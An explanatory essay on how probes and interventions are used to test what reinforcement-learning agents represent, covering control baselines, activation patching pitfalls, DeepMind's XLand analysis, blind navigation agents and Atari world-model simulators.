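Researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang favour simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues favour whichever performs best. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) therefore reports results for both kinds. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that either standard is easy to game by itself and that researchers should judge probes by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies by training wider and wider probes on both real and shuffled labels, to see whether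 extra capacity helps more with the real ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind selectivity, that only the probe can be responsible for success on arbitrary labels. When the same control task was run on a network with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially, so it must depend on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations make individual words easy to identify, not that the probe is too powerful. This is consistent with an earlier result from Hewitt and Liang, who found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

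### Did training put the information there?

A probe can do well against its controls even if the agent learned nothing, because the fact may already be in the input. While the food is in view, for example, the pixels contain its position, and even a network with random weights preserves much of that information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes calling a world representation "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read the same facts from the raw input. Researchers can check this by training the same kind of probe on the agent's observations, as Bush and colleagues did.

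A probe on the current image is too easy a baseline to beat when the food is hidden, because the image doesn't show the food. Beating it shows only that the network has kept some information from earlier images. A recurrent network with random weights can do that too, because each update mixes the old memory state with the new image, and a trace of the rolling food may remain for several steps. A fairer baseline is the same network before training, run through the same episodes.

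Probes can do surprisingly well on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed BERT, a language network, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

The test behind that result compares the trained network's score with those of 100 random copies. If k copies score at least as well as the trained network, then p = (1 + k)/101, so a network that beats all of them gets p ≈ 0.0099. BERT's middle layers did pass this test for parts of speech. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the representations of single words and survives a pass through random layers.

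The same comparison with an untrained network can weaken claims about a learned simulator. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) added a probe's error to the simulator's training objective. Features of the world that were not part of the objective were easier to decode from the trained simulator than from an untrained network only when the probe's error was heavily weighted.

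Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why linear probes work so well on random networks. A wide network computes many different functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input. In their simulation, random networks about 100 units wide were enough for a linear probe to recover two coordinates almost perfectly.

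They also suggest predicting the activations from the facts. If the facts dominate what the network represents, they should explain most of the variation in its activations. At a width of 1,024, probes decoded the facts from both a network trained with a penalty on large weights and a random network, but the facts explained 99% of the variation in the trained network and only about 20% in the random one.

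Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a vision network, on drawn scenes. Probes explained 88% of the variation in the objects' positions, compared with 33% for an untrained copy, or 66% when the untrained copy's probe was better tuned. Conversely, the positions explained 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. Training had clearly made a difference, but the positions were a small part of what the network represented. A small share would not necessarily count against an agent, which has to keep track of walls and its own speed as well as food.

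### Correlated facts and missed facts

A probe trained to predict one fact may rely on another that is correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that instead detects which word is present. In the arena, the agent may turn towards the food as it disappears. Its activations then encode which way it is facing, and a probe for the food's position could score well from that alone. Comparing the result with a probe of an untrained network would not reveal the problem if the untrained network never turns towards food. We could instead turn the agent at random once the food is hidden, and test the probe on episodes where the agent no longer faces the food's position.

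Probes can also miss information that is there. Suppose two activations have the same sign when the food is on the left and opposite signs when it is on the right. Together they determine which side the food is on, but no weighted sum of them separates the two cases, so a linear probe fails, although a probe with a hidden layer could succeed.

Sometimes a probe fails because its training went wrong. This happened to some probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which warns against treating such failures as evidence that the information is absent. The paper also describes a useful check, planting an artificial signal in the activations to see whether the probe can find it. If the probe finds the planted signal but nothing in the original activations, that only rules out signals like the planted one.

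### Does the agent use the information?

Networks often carry information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose task required a property of a sentence, such as its tense, with networks whose task did not. Probes for the property scored about the same on both. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the language model answered incorrectly. An agent could likewise carry the food's position in its memory and still head for the widest wall.

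The check for use is an intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. One method adds the probe's own weights to the activations:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. This raises the probe's total by α(w₁² + … + wₙ²), so with a large enough α the probe will answer "left" wherever the food is. Only the agent's behaviour is evidence. If the food is on the right and the agent now goes to the left wall, its policy probably depends on something in that direction. A good comparison is a random vector of the same length, which Bush and colleagues used with the Sokoban agent, since any large disturbance might send an agent off course.

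Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' locations, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Choosing the layer with the best probe score would therefore have missed the layers where patching changed the answer.

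An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The dead-salmon paper describes a network in which two units copy the same input and the output switches on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two units together. An agent that stores two copies of the food's position could likewise behave the same after one copy is removed.

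### How a successful intervention can mislead

When researchers edit activations, they may create a state that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states with three common methods of intervention. In their simplest example, a network's natural states, plotted by two activations, fill a disc of radius r. If we take the horizontal value from a state at the right-hand edge and the vertical value from one at the top, the new state is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

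This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network that answers "A" if any of three units is active. Inputs of type A activate the first or second unit, and inputs of type B activate none. Adding the average difference between the types to a B input changes the answer to "A". For one of the B inputs, however, the answer changes only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens with natural inputs. The network reaches the expected answer by a route it does not normally use, so the experiment seems to confirm how it tells A from B when it does not.

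To reduce the risk of hidden routes, Grant and colleagues train the intervention to keep edited activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. On an artificial task, this cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the intervention's success rate. They caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that all hidden routes are gone.

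*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise even from small edits. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y. x is 1 when the food is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network depends on it. y would steer the agent left if it rose, but it is always 0.

A researcher searches for a direction that controls the agent and finds the diagonal between x and y. In an episode with the food on the right, the state is (−1, 0). The researcher replaces its component along the diagonal with the component from an episode with the food on the left, where the state is (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). This raises y, so the agent goes left. In ordinary episodes, the food's position in this layer never affects what the agent does, but the intervention makes the diagonal seem to carry that position to the policy.

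Copying both activations shows that the effect was an illusion, because the state becomes (1, 0), y stays at 0 and nothing happens. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a language model choosing between two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%.

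Researchers disagree about how much this undermines such experiments. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that a layer could contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, but think this is probably uncommon. Comparing a direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole layer doesn't settle the question, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location.

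Patching an agent's whole memory can show that the memory affects its behavior, but not which information in the memory is responsible. Suppose we copy the memory from an episode with the food on the left, and the agent goes left. We have also copied the agent's record of its own heading and movements, and either could have made it go left.

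## What did the probes of DeepMind's XLand agents find?

In July 2021, DeepMind presented agents that could play many different games in simulated 3D worlds, including games they had not met in training. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) credited the agents with a basic awareness of their own bodies and of passing time, and said that they "clearly recognise the reward states of their environment". *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presents the evidence, which combines an analysis of activations with behavioural tests.

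### Games made of relations between objects

In DeepMind's XLand environment, a generator builds each world from floor tiles at different heights, joins some of them with ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. Up to three players move around and pick up objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

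A player's goal consists of conditions that are either true or false, such as "the black pyramid is near the yellow sphere". Four relations (being near, being on, seeing and holding) yield 212 basic conditions. The generator can negate conditions, join them with "and" to make an option, and join several options with "or". If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

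r = max over options (min over the conditions in that option).

The player therefore earns a reward of 1 at every step when at least one option is fully met, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps (two minutes).

DeepMind trained five generations of agents in sequence. From the second generation on, each agent began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, whose games and worlds did not appear in training, though a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a person.

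### What each part of the network receives

The researchers analysed three modules of the agent's network. One is a recurrent memory, which receives the camera image and readings from the agent's own body, but not the goal. Another is the goal embedding, which turns the goal into a list of 256 numbers.

The third module, called goal attention, uses the goal embedding to pick out relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates how much reward each would bring. It then blends the results, giving each a weight proportional to e^(v/0.1), where v is that estimate. If one option's estimate is 0.2 higher than another's, it gets about 7.4 times the weight. The policy uses this blend to choose its moves.

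The network also contains a predictor that uses the memory to estimate whether each condition in the goal is currently true. During training, the simulator supplied the right answers and the algorithm adjusted the network to reduce the predictor's errors. This auxiliary loss, a training objective used alongside reward, makes it harder to tell what the agent learned on its own.

### An earlier analysis of capture the flag

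DeepMind researchers had previously used ordinary linear probes on agents that played capture the flag in a first-person video game. For *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five moments spanning the past, present and future, which made 200 facts to decode. They trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on episodes not used in training.

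One fact the researchers probed for was whether both flags were away from their bases. Given one situation where this was true and one where it was false, the probe scored the true one higher 91% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained only against itself. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

Some facts could be read from a single unit, such as one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. But the game shows the flags' status on screen, and the network receives its previous reward as an input, so a unit that tracks the flag may be copying the display. Jaderberg and colleagues found some evidence of this for a unit that signalled whether an opponent held the flag. In one sequence, the unit was sensitive first to the image of the opponents, and then to the on-screen information after the flag was returned.

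### Sorting states without labels

For XLand, Stooke and colleagues used a self-organising map, which groups similar activations without any information about what they mean. Their map has 900 units arranged in a disc, and each unit holds a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. For every recorded state, the training procedure finds the unit whose numbers are closest, then shifts the numbers of that unit and its neighbours on the disc slightly towards the state. As a result, nearby units come to represent similar states. The researchers trained a separate map for each of the three modules.

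The researchers used facts about the game only after they had grouped the states by unit. For each unit, they calculated the share of its states in which a property, such as the agent holding an object, was true. If that share reached a threshold, they predicted "true" for all of the unit's states, which is a majority vote when the threshold is one half. They counted the information as present if the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true states and the accuracy on false states, was at least 0.8.

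| Property | Where the map found it | What the network had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the episode | Memory, goal attention | No clock among its inputs |
| Holding an object | Memory, goal attention | A direct input |
| One unmet condition, or more than one | Goal embedding, goal attention | The goal, and a predictor trained on the right answers |
| One option in the goal, or more than one | Goal embedding only | The goal |

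The second row weakens the claim about the agents' bodies. The agent's inputs include a signal that is 1 when the agent holds an object and 0 otherwise, so the memory only has to pass this on. Similarly, the number of options in the last row is part of the goal that the network receives.

Time is more interesting, since the network has to keep track of it somehow. But the map only separated the first half of an episode from the second, and the halves differ in other ways. By the second half, a successful agent has usually found the objects it needs and may have stopped moving. A map that grouped states by these differences would also appear to encode time. The researchers could have checked for this by testing the map only on states where the agent was still searching.

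### Were the groups scored on the states that labelled them?

A probe should be tested on episodes that were not used to fit it, but Stooke and colleagues do not describe such a split. Their formula also uses the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy, so the labels, the threshold and the score all seem to come from the same states.

How much scoring on the same data matters depends on the property. The paper's main text gives 30,000 episodes, but the appendix gives 3,000, with 60 states from each. The appendix's figure works out to 180,000 states, or an average of 200 per unit. If the states in each group of 200 were independent, even coin-flip labels would match their group's majority only about 53% of the time, so scoring on the same data would add little.

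States from one episode are not independent, though, because they share a world and a goal, and the goal embedding may hardly change from step to step. All 60 states from an episode could then fall into the same group, leaving each group with about three episodes. If a single coin flip decided the label for all the states in an episode, the majority label in a group of three episodes would be right 75% of the time on average, which is uncomfortably close to the 80% threshold.

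This casts doubt on only some of the results. The goal embedding's input does contain the number of options, regardless of the map's score. The problem also has less effect on results about facts that change often within an episode, such as whether the agent is holding an object. But the analysis does not report a baseline for the map from either an untrained network or shuffled labels, so it was less careful in this respect than the capture-the-flag study.

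One advantage of the map over an ordinary linear probe is that it forms its groups before it has any labels, so a property that matches the groups probably corresponds to a large difference in the activations. A linear probe can find any direction that predicts the label, even one that accounts for very little of the activity.

### Does the agent recognise a rewarding state?

The researchers put most weight on the finding that the agent's activations differ depending on whether it is earning reward. The agent isn't given its current or past rewards as input while playing, so Stooke and colleagues conclude that it must work out from the images how the objects are related and whether those relations satisfy the goal.

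The first part of this inference is sound. Unlike the capture-the-flag agent, the XLand agent had no reward input from which to copy information, so something in its observations, together with the goal, must have separated the two kinds of state on the map.

It is less clear how much the agent discovered through reinforcement learning. The designers trained the predictor on the correct answer for every condition in the goal. From those answers and the goal, the network can compute the reward by taking a minimum and a maximum, as in the formula above. The designers therefore taught the agent most of what it needed to compute the reward. They also trained the internal value estimates to agree with a second value estimate that did receive the previous reward, though the policy never used that second estimate.

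The XLand agents do represent whether their goal is met, but they were taught to do so. The result is therefore poor evidence that an agent trained on reward alone would learn to represent this.

The map may also have reflected something that merely accompanies reward. A trained agent is probably more likely to be earning reward late in an episode, and it may stand still once it has succeeded. We could test this by keeping the scene fixed and changing the goal. Suppose the black pyramid is near the yellow sphere. This state is rewarding if the goal is "pyramid near sphere" but not if it is "pyramid not near sphere", even when the images, the time and the agent's movements up to that point are identical. If changing the goal moved the activations in the goal-attention module from the rewarding groups to the unrewarding ones, the module would have to be comparing the scene with the goal.

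Stooke and colleagues added a stricter property, which they call being in a rewarding state and knowing it. A state counts if it is rewarding and the predictor is right about every condition in the option that the agent has satisfied. This property also showed up in the map. But if the predictor is usually right in rewarding states, the stricter property covers nearly the same states as the original, so finding it adds little evidence.

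### What the map did not find

The researchers report that no module represented the state of every condition in the goal, including conditions in options the agent was not pursuing. They take this as a sign that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings, attending mainly to what matters for its current option.

The definition in their appendix does not fit this reading well. The property they tested is true when all of the predictor's answers are correct, so the map had to separate those states from states where the predictor made a mistake. This tests whether the activations reveal the predictor's errors, not whether they contain the conditions themselves.

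An agent might have a goal with two options, "pyramid near sphere" and "pyramid on the orange floor". If the predictor is right about the orange floor 95% of the time while the agent carries the pyramid to the sphere, the memory must contain good information about the option the agent is ignoring. The map could still fail the researchers' test, because there may be nothing to distinguish the 5% of states in which the predictor is wrong. The predictor's accuracy on conditions in the unused options would be a more direct check, but the paper does not report it. The auxiliary loss covered those conditions too, so training pushed the network to track them.

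A map this coarse can miss information even with a better-chosen property. If the activations change much more with the agent's location than with a sphere's position, the map will group states by location. Each group may then contain equal numbers of states with the sphere on the left and on the right. The majority vote would be no better than guessing, although a linear probe might read the sphere's position perfectly.

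### Did the agent use the information?

Stooke and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations they had mapped would change the agent's behaviour. They argue that information about time and about holding an object is probably useful to the agent, because it carries over from the memory to the goal-attention module. But the module computes its output from the memory, so some of the memory's contents may pass through whether or not they are useful.

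The case is stronger for the values the network assigns to different options, because the weighting formula makes the policy depend on them. In one episode, an agent could earn reward in several ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, and its value estimate for the floor option was closest to its estimate for the whole goal. About two and a half seconds in, the sphere came into view. The estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead.

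This is only one episode, and the designers built the module to weigh options this way, so the switch is not evidence that the agent invented a strategy. Unlike the map, though, it connects a readable internal quantity to a choice through a known mechanism. A straightforward intervention would be to lower the estimate for the sphere option as the sphere appears and see whether the agent carries on to the orange floor.

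### Changing the goal halfway through

A behavioural experiment offers better evidence about how the agent uses its goal. During training, the goal never changed within an episode. Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks with one condition each, let the agent pursue one goal for 450 steps, and then replaced it with another for the remaining 900. The other players did nothing. For comparison, the researchers also wiped the agent's memory at the switch, so that it was in effect starting a new episode.

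Changing the goal input reliably changed what the agent did. After the change, it did almost exactly as well with its old memory as with a fresh one, so it had not become stuck on the first goal and was not merely carrying out a routine chosen at the start.

The network's design makes this less surprising, because the goal enters only after the recurrent memory. The memory therefore contains no direct record of the old goal that could interfere with the new one. The researchers suggest that this design may explain how easily the agent adapts.

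The near-identical scores also show no benefit from having spent 450 steps in the world. An agent that had learned where things were in that time should have reached its new target sooner than one with no memory of the place. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since an agent that finds its target within a few seconds collects nearly the full reward either way. Harder searches, in which the agent sees the target early and then loses sight of it, would test whether it remembered the location.

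### Trial and error

In another episode, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reached an arrangement that worked and stopped.

The agent stopped changing the arrangement without a reward signal to indicate success, which suggests that it may have been experimenting and recognised the solution. But its estimate of future reward remained low even after it stopped, which is odd if it had recognised the solution. Researchers could test this by comparing how long the agent leaves correct and incorrect arrangements alone over many episodes.

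This behaviour plausibly comes from training. The first two generations were repeatedly rewarded for meeting a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to keep changing things. The third generation began by imitating the best of these agents, but only at steps that did not follow a reward. This would teach an agent to keep moving objects around until the goal is met. The habit may work well in new games even if the agent has no idea why a particular arrangement fails.

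The same uncertainty applies to an episode of apparent tool use. The agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects until a slab landed against the edge, froze it in place and climbed up. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviours often look accidental, though they occur consistently. In the paper's hand-written tests, however, the agent never earned reward on a climbing task with a very similar description. The layouts may have differed, but one successful video is weak evidence of a general skill.

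### Tests written by hand

The list contains 42 tasks, and the agent earned some reward in 36 of them. These included hide and seek, capture the flag and two tests labelled "object permanence". In those two tests, the agent sees a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other, then has to choose a path that takes both out of view.

Passing these two tests is weak evidence of memory by itself. An agent could pass without remembering anything if it set off towards the right cube while the cube was still visible and then followed the path. An agent choosing at random would also pass about half the time, since it needed only one rewarded step. The tests had no control condition in which the cubes stayed in view.

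Agents can pass the same task with very different behaviour. In another task, the agent had to keep a sphere from touching the bottom of a slope without holding it. An agent from the fourth generation kept lifting the sphere and letting go, earning reward during the brief falls. The final agent threw it up the slope and often pinned it against a wall with its body. Both earned reward, but only the final agent had found a way to keep the sphere from rolling down.

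The agents failed at tasks where a wide chasm separated them from their target. They could have built a ramp across, but they fell in and could not get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. A simpler description is that they never learned to avoid such places, because every training world allowed a way back.

The agent also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, although that player was programmed to follow it. The researchers attribute this to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want or believe. But after about half an hour of further training (100 million steps) on an easy version of the task, the agent succeeded consistently. It could have learned just to walk to the floor and wait, so neither the failure nor the later success establishes what it understood about the other player.

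## Do trained agents carry a map or model of their world?

In its analysis of the XLand agents, DeepMind looked for knowledge of the present moment, such as whether an agent was holding an object. An agent can have this knowledge without knowing how the places around it connect or what would happen if it pushed a block. Researchers use "world model" for all three kinds of knowledge, so two papers that report a world model may describe quite different things.

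### State, map and predictive model

A world representation is information about the environment contained in an agent's activations, such as the position of food that has rolled behind a wall. A map is a world representation of how places are laid out, including places the agent can't currently perceive. An agent with a map could head for a gap between two walls that it had passed earlier but never used. A predictive model gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action, such as an 80% chance that the food rolls free if the agent pushes a certain block. An agent can have a good map without a predictive model, just as someone can memorise the position of every piece on a chessboard without knowing how the pieces move.

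Li and colleagues' criteria apply to representations of the world's state, including maps, but not to representations of the effects of actions. They ask whether the network learned the representation and whether the representation is emergent and causal. It is emergent only if the same facts can't be read just as simply from the network's output. For example, finding the food's position inside a network trained to report it would be no surprise. A representation is causal if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns the camera image into a position on a floor plan and chooses its movements from that position.

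By these criteria, an agent could behave perfectly without having a model of its world. A program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses by looking up move sequences in a long table, but Li and colleagues see little point in calling such a table a model of the game.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model in predictive terms, as any set of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) whose errors stay within a known bound. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

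### Finding the way without seeing

Animals find their way by landmarks, smells and stars, which makes it hard to tell whether they also use a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) removed these cues by training agents that cannot see, hear or feel anything. Each trip starts at a random place in a simulated copy of a real house, and the agent has to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". At every step it receives the target's coordinates and its own position and heading, but nothing about walls or furniture. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

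The agents had a recurrent memory and trained with a version of PPO for about two billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. They earned reward for getting closer to the target along the shortest walkable route and for stopping there. The simulator used the true floor plan to calculate this reward, but the agents were never trained to reproduce the plan.

In 18 unfamiliar buildings, the agents completed 95.1% of their trips. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, on a scale where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failed trip counts as zero. Wijmans and colleagues also wrote a simple program that heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits. It always arrived, but its efficiency was only 46%, even with a hint about whether to follow each wall to the left or the right. The trained agents also spent most of their time near walls, but they were evidently using a better strategy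 than the simple program's.

The agents trained in many buildings could not have memorised the test buildings, so they had to gather new information on each trip and hold it in memory. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned almost perfect routes there, then failed every trip in a new building. Its knowledge was in its network's weights, which did not change after training.

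To find out how far back the agents' memory reached, the researchers rebuilt it from only the last k steps. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit, which suggests that the poor performance wasn't only due to agents being unused to a shortened memory. This is good evidence that the agents use information from hundreds of steps earlier, but not that the information amounts to a map.

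The agents' memory also contains information about collisions, although they have no sense of touch. A linear probe of the memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last move had hit something, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is a low baseline if collisions are much rarer than free moves. The result is still plausible, because an agent that tries to go forward and finds that it has hardly moved can infer that it hit a wall. The probe alone shows only that the information can be decoded.

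### A second agent inherits the memory

In a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, someone carried a chimpanzee around while food was hidden in various places. Once released, it took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues designed a similar test for agents. After one agent reached its target, they copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design and sent that agent on the same trip from the start. They had trained the second agent to work with such memories, but neither agent had been in the test buildings before.

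The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but the memory accounts for only part of that difference. The researchers also tested two control groups. One started with an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route. Both controls scored about 72%, 13 points below the second agent. They did better than the first agent partly because they only attempted trips that it had completed. Excluding the first agent's failures would by itself raise its efficiency to about 66%.

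The 13 points are therefore the better measure, and still a large effect. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one, so training must have taught the first agent to store something that helps with navigation.

The first agent's memory held more than a sequence of moves, because it helped the second agent as much on the return trip, from the target to the start, as on the way out. But much of the gain came from leaving out detours. The researchers labelled 216 of the first agent's trips by hand and found that 62% included at least one loop out and back, with an average length of 101 steps. The second agent skipped many of these loops and also crossed floor that the first agent had never touched, though it stayed close to the first agent's path. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the two paths were on average 0.32 metres apart on the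 way out and 0.55 metres apart on the way back.

Those distances are one or two steps. A remembered route with the loops removed, plus a habit of cutting corners, would explain most of these results. Sending the second agent to a new target some distance from the old route would be a harder test of whether the memory holds a map.

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They do not claim to have found a cognitive map in the stricter sense of the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel. That sense requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point without being told its own position, whereas the blind agents always receive theirs.

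In another test, the researchers switched off the second agent's position readings too. It had only the inherited memory and its own last action, but it often completed trips of up to 5 metres. To do this, an agent has to work out how each move changes its position, which is a simple kind of prediction. But the second agent had extra training for this test, including a reward for turning the right way, so it may have learned the skill during that training instead of getting it from the memory.

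The transplant experiment comes closer than an ordinary probe to showing that an agent uses the memory, since an agent acted on its contents. But that was a second agent, which had learned to read the memory much as a large probe would. The first agent depends on its long memory and probably uses the same information, but Wijmans and colleagues did not test this by altering the memory. If adding a non-existent wall to the memory made the first agent take a detour, that would be direct evidence.

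### Drawing the floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder, a multi-layer network, to draw a plan of the building from the first agent's final memory. For every spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, the decoder predicted whether the floor was free. Its score was the area shared by the predicted and true plans, divided by the total area covered by either. The score averaged 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. If the predicted and true areas were the same size, a score of 32.5% would mean that about half of each overlapped the other.

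This result shows only what can be decoded from the agent's memory, and some of the plan comes from what the decoder learned about buildings. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers acknowledge that the memory alone does not determine these parts of the plan. But both decoders could learn what buildings look like, so the gap between 32.5% and 12.5% comes from what the trained agent stored.

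Other decoders recovered the agent's positions from up to 256 steps earlier, but less accurately for positions on a detour than for those on the main route. The agent seems to remember what it needs to reach its target and lose much of the rest, which helps explain why the second agent left the detours out.

Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried the same decoding on an agent with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory scored lower than the untrained agent's on the overlap measure (40.1% to 42.9%) but higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% to 53.1%). They suspect that an agent learns to build a map only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the next doorway may not need one. If so, the result for blind agents does not carry over to agents with cameras, which are far more common.

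### Inside two simulators of Atari games

Other agents, like Dreamer-v3, learn a simulator of their environment. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two such agents, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, called tokens, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

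Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game and read the true positions of the ball and paddles from the console's memory. For each layer, Zhang trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, a small network with two hidden layers. The table gives the best layer's R² for Breakout. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

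| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |

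The nonlinear probes did only slightly better than the linear ones, and in Pong both kinds scored at least 0.97 on the ball with both simulators. Zhang concludes that the simulators represent the game in an approximately linear form. This is true of their best layers, but in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

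Under Li and colleagues' criterion, the paddle's position does not count as learned, because a linear probe can read it from the raw pixels. The ball is a better case, but the baselines are less convincing than they look. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0 if it is kept from memorising its training examples, so scores near −0.5 suggest that the probes overfitted. If the raw-pixel probe received full-colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, Zhang had to fit 12,288 weights on only 8,000 frames. The probe's score of −1.31 may therefore reflect how it was fitted more than what the pixels contain.

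It is also unclear how much of this comes from prediction. Probes of the part of IRIS that compresses single frames scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes of the part that predicts the next frame scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. Zhang suggests that the predicting part deals with change over time, which probes of single frames may miss. Probing for the ball's speed and direction would test this more directly.

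Zhang then intervened on a middle layer of IRIS by pushing its activations along the probe's direction for each fact. The harder the push, the more the predicted tokens changed, with a correlation of 0.96 or more. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the simulator uses the representations, but a harder push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper does not compare the probe's directions with random ones. Zhang also did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the place the edit implied. The effects for the ball were very small, about a sixteenth of those for the paddle.

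Even a perfect result would apply only to the simulator, not to the separate policy network that chooses the agent's actions. If a simulator of Pong tracked the ball exactly, the opponent's paddle would still follow the ball in every episode it generated. A policy trained on those episodes could learn to watch the paddle, as the agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied did, and ignore the ball. Even Dreamer-v3's policy, which acts on the simulator's own summary, may use only part of that summary.

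Li and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see "no mystery" about where the model is when designers build in a simulator, but find a world representation more surprising in an agent that nobody trained to make predictions. They cite the blind agents as an example.

### Must a capable agent contain a predictive model?

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment, however the agent was designed or trained.

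The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. At δ = 0 the agent must be optimal, and at δ = 1 it may fail completely.

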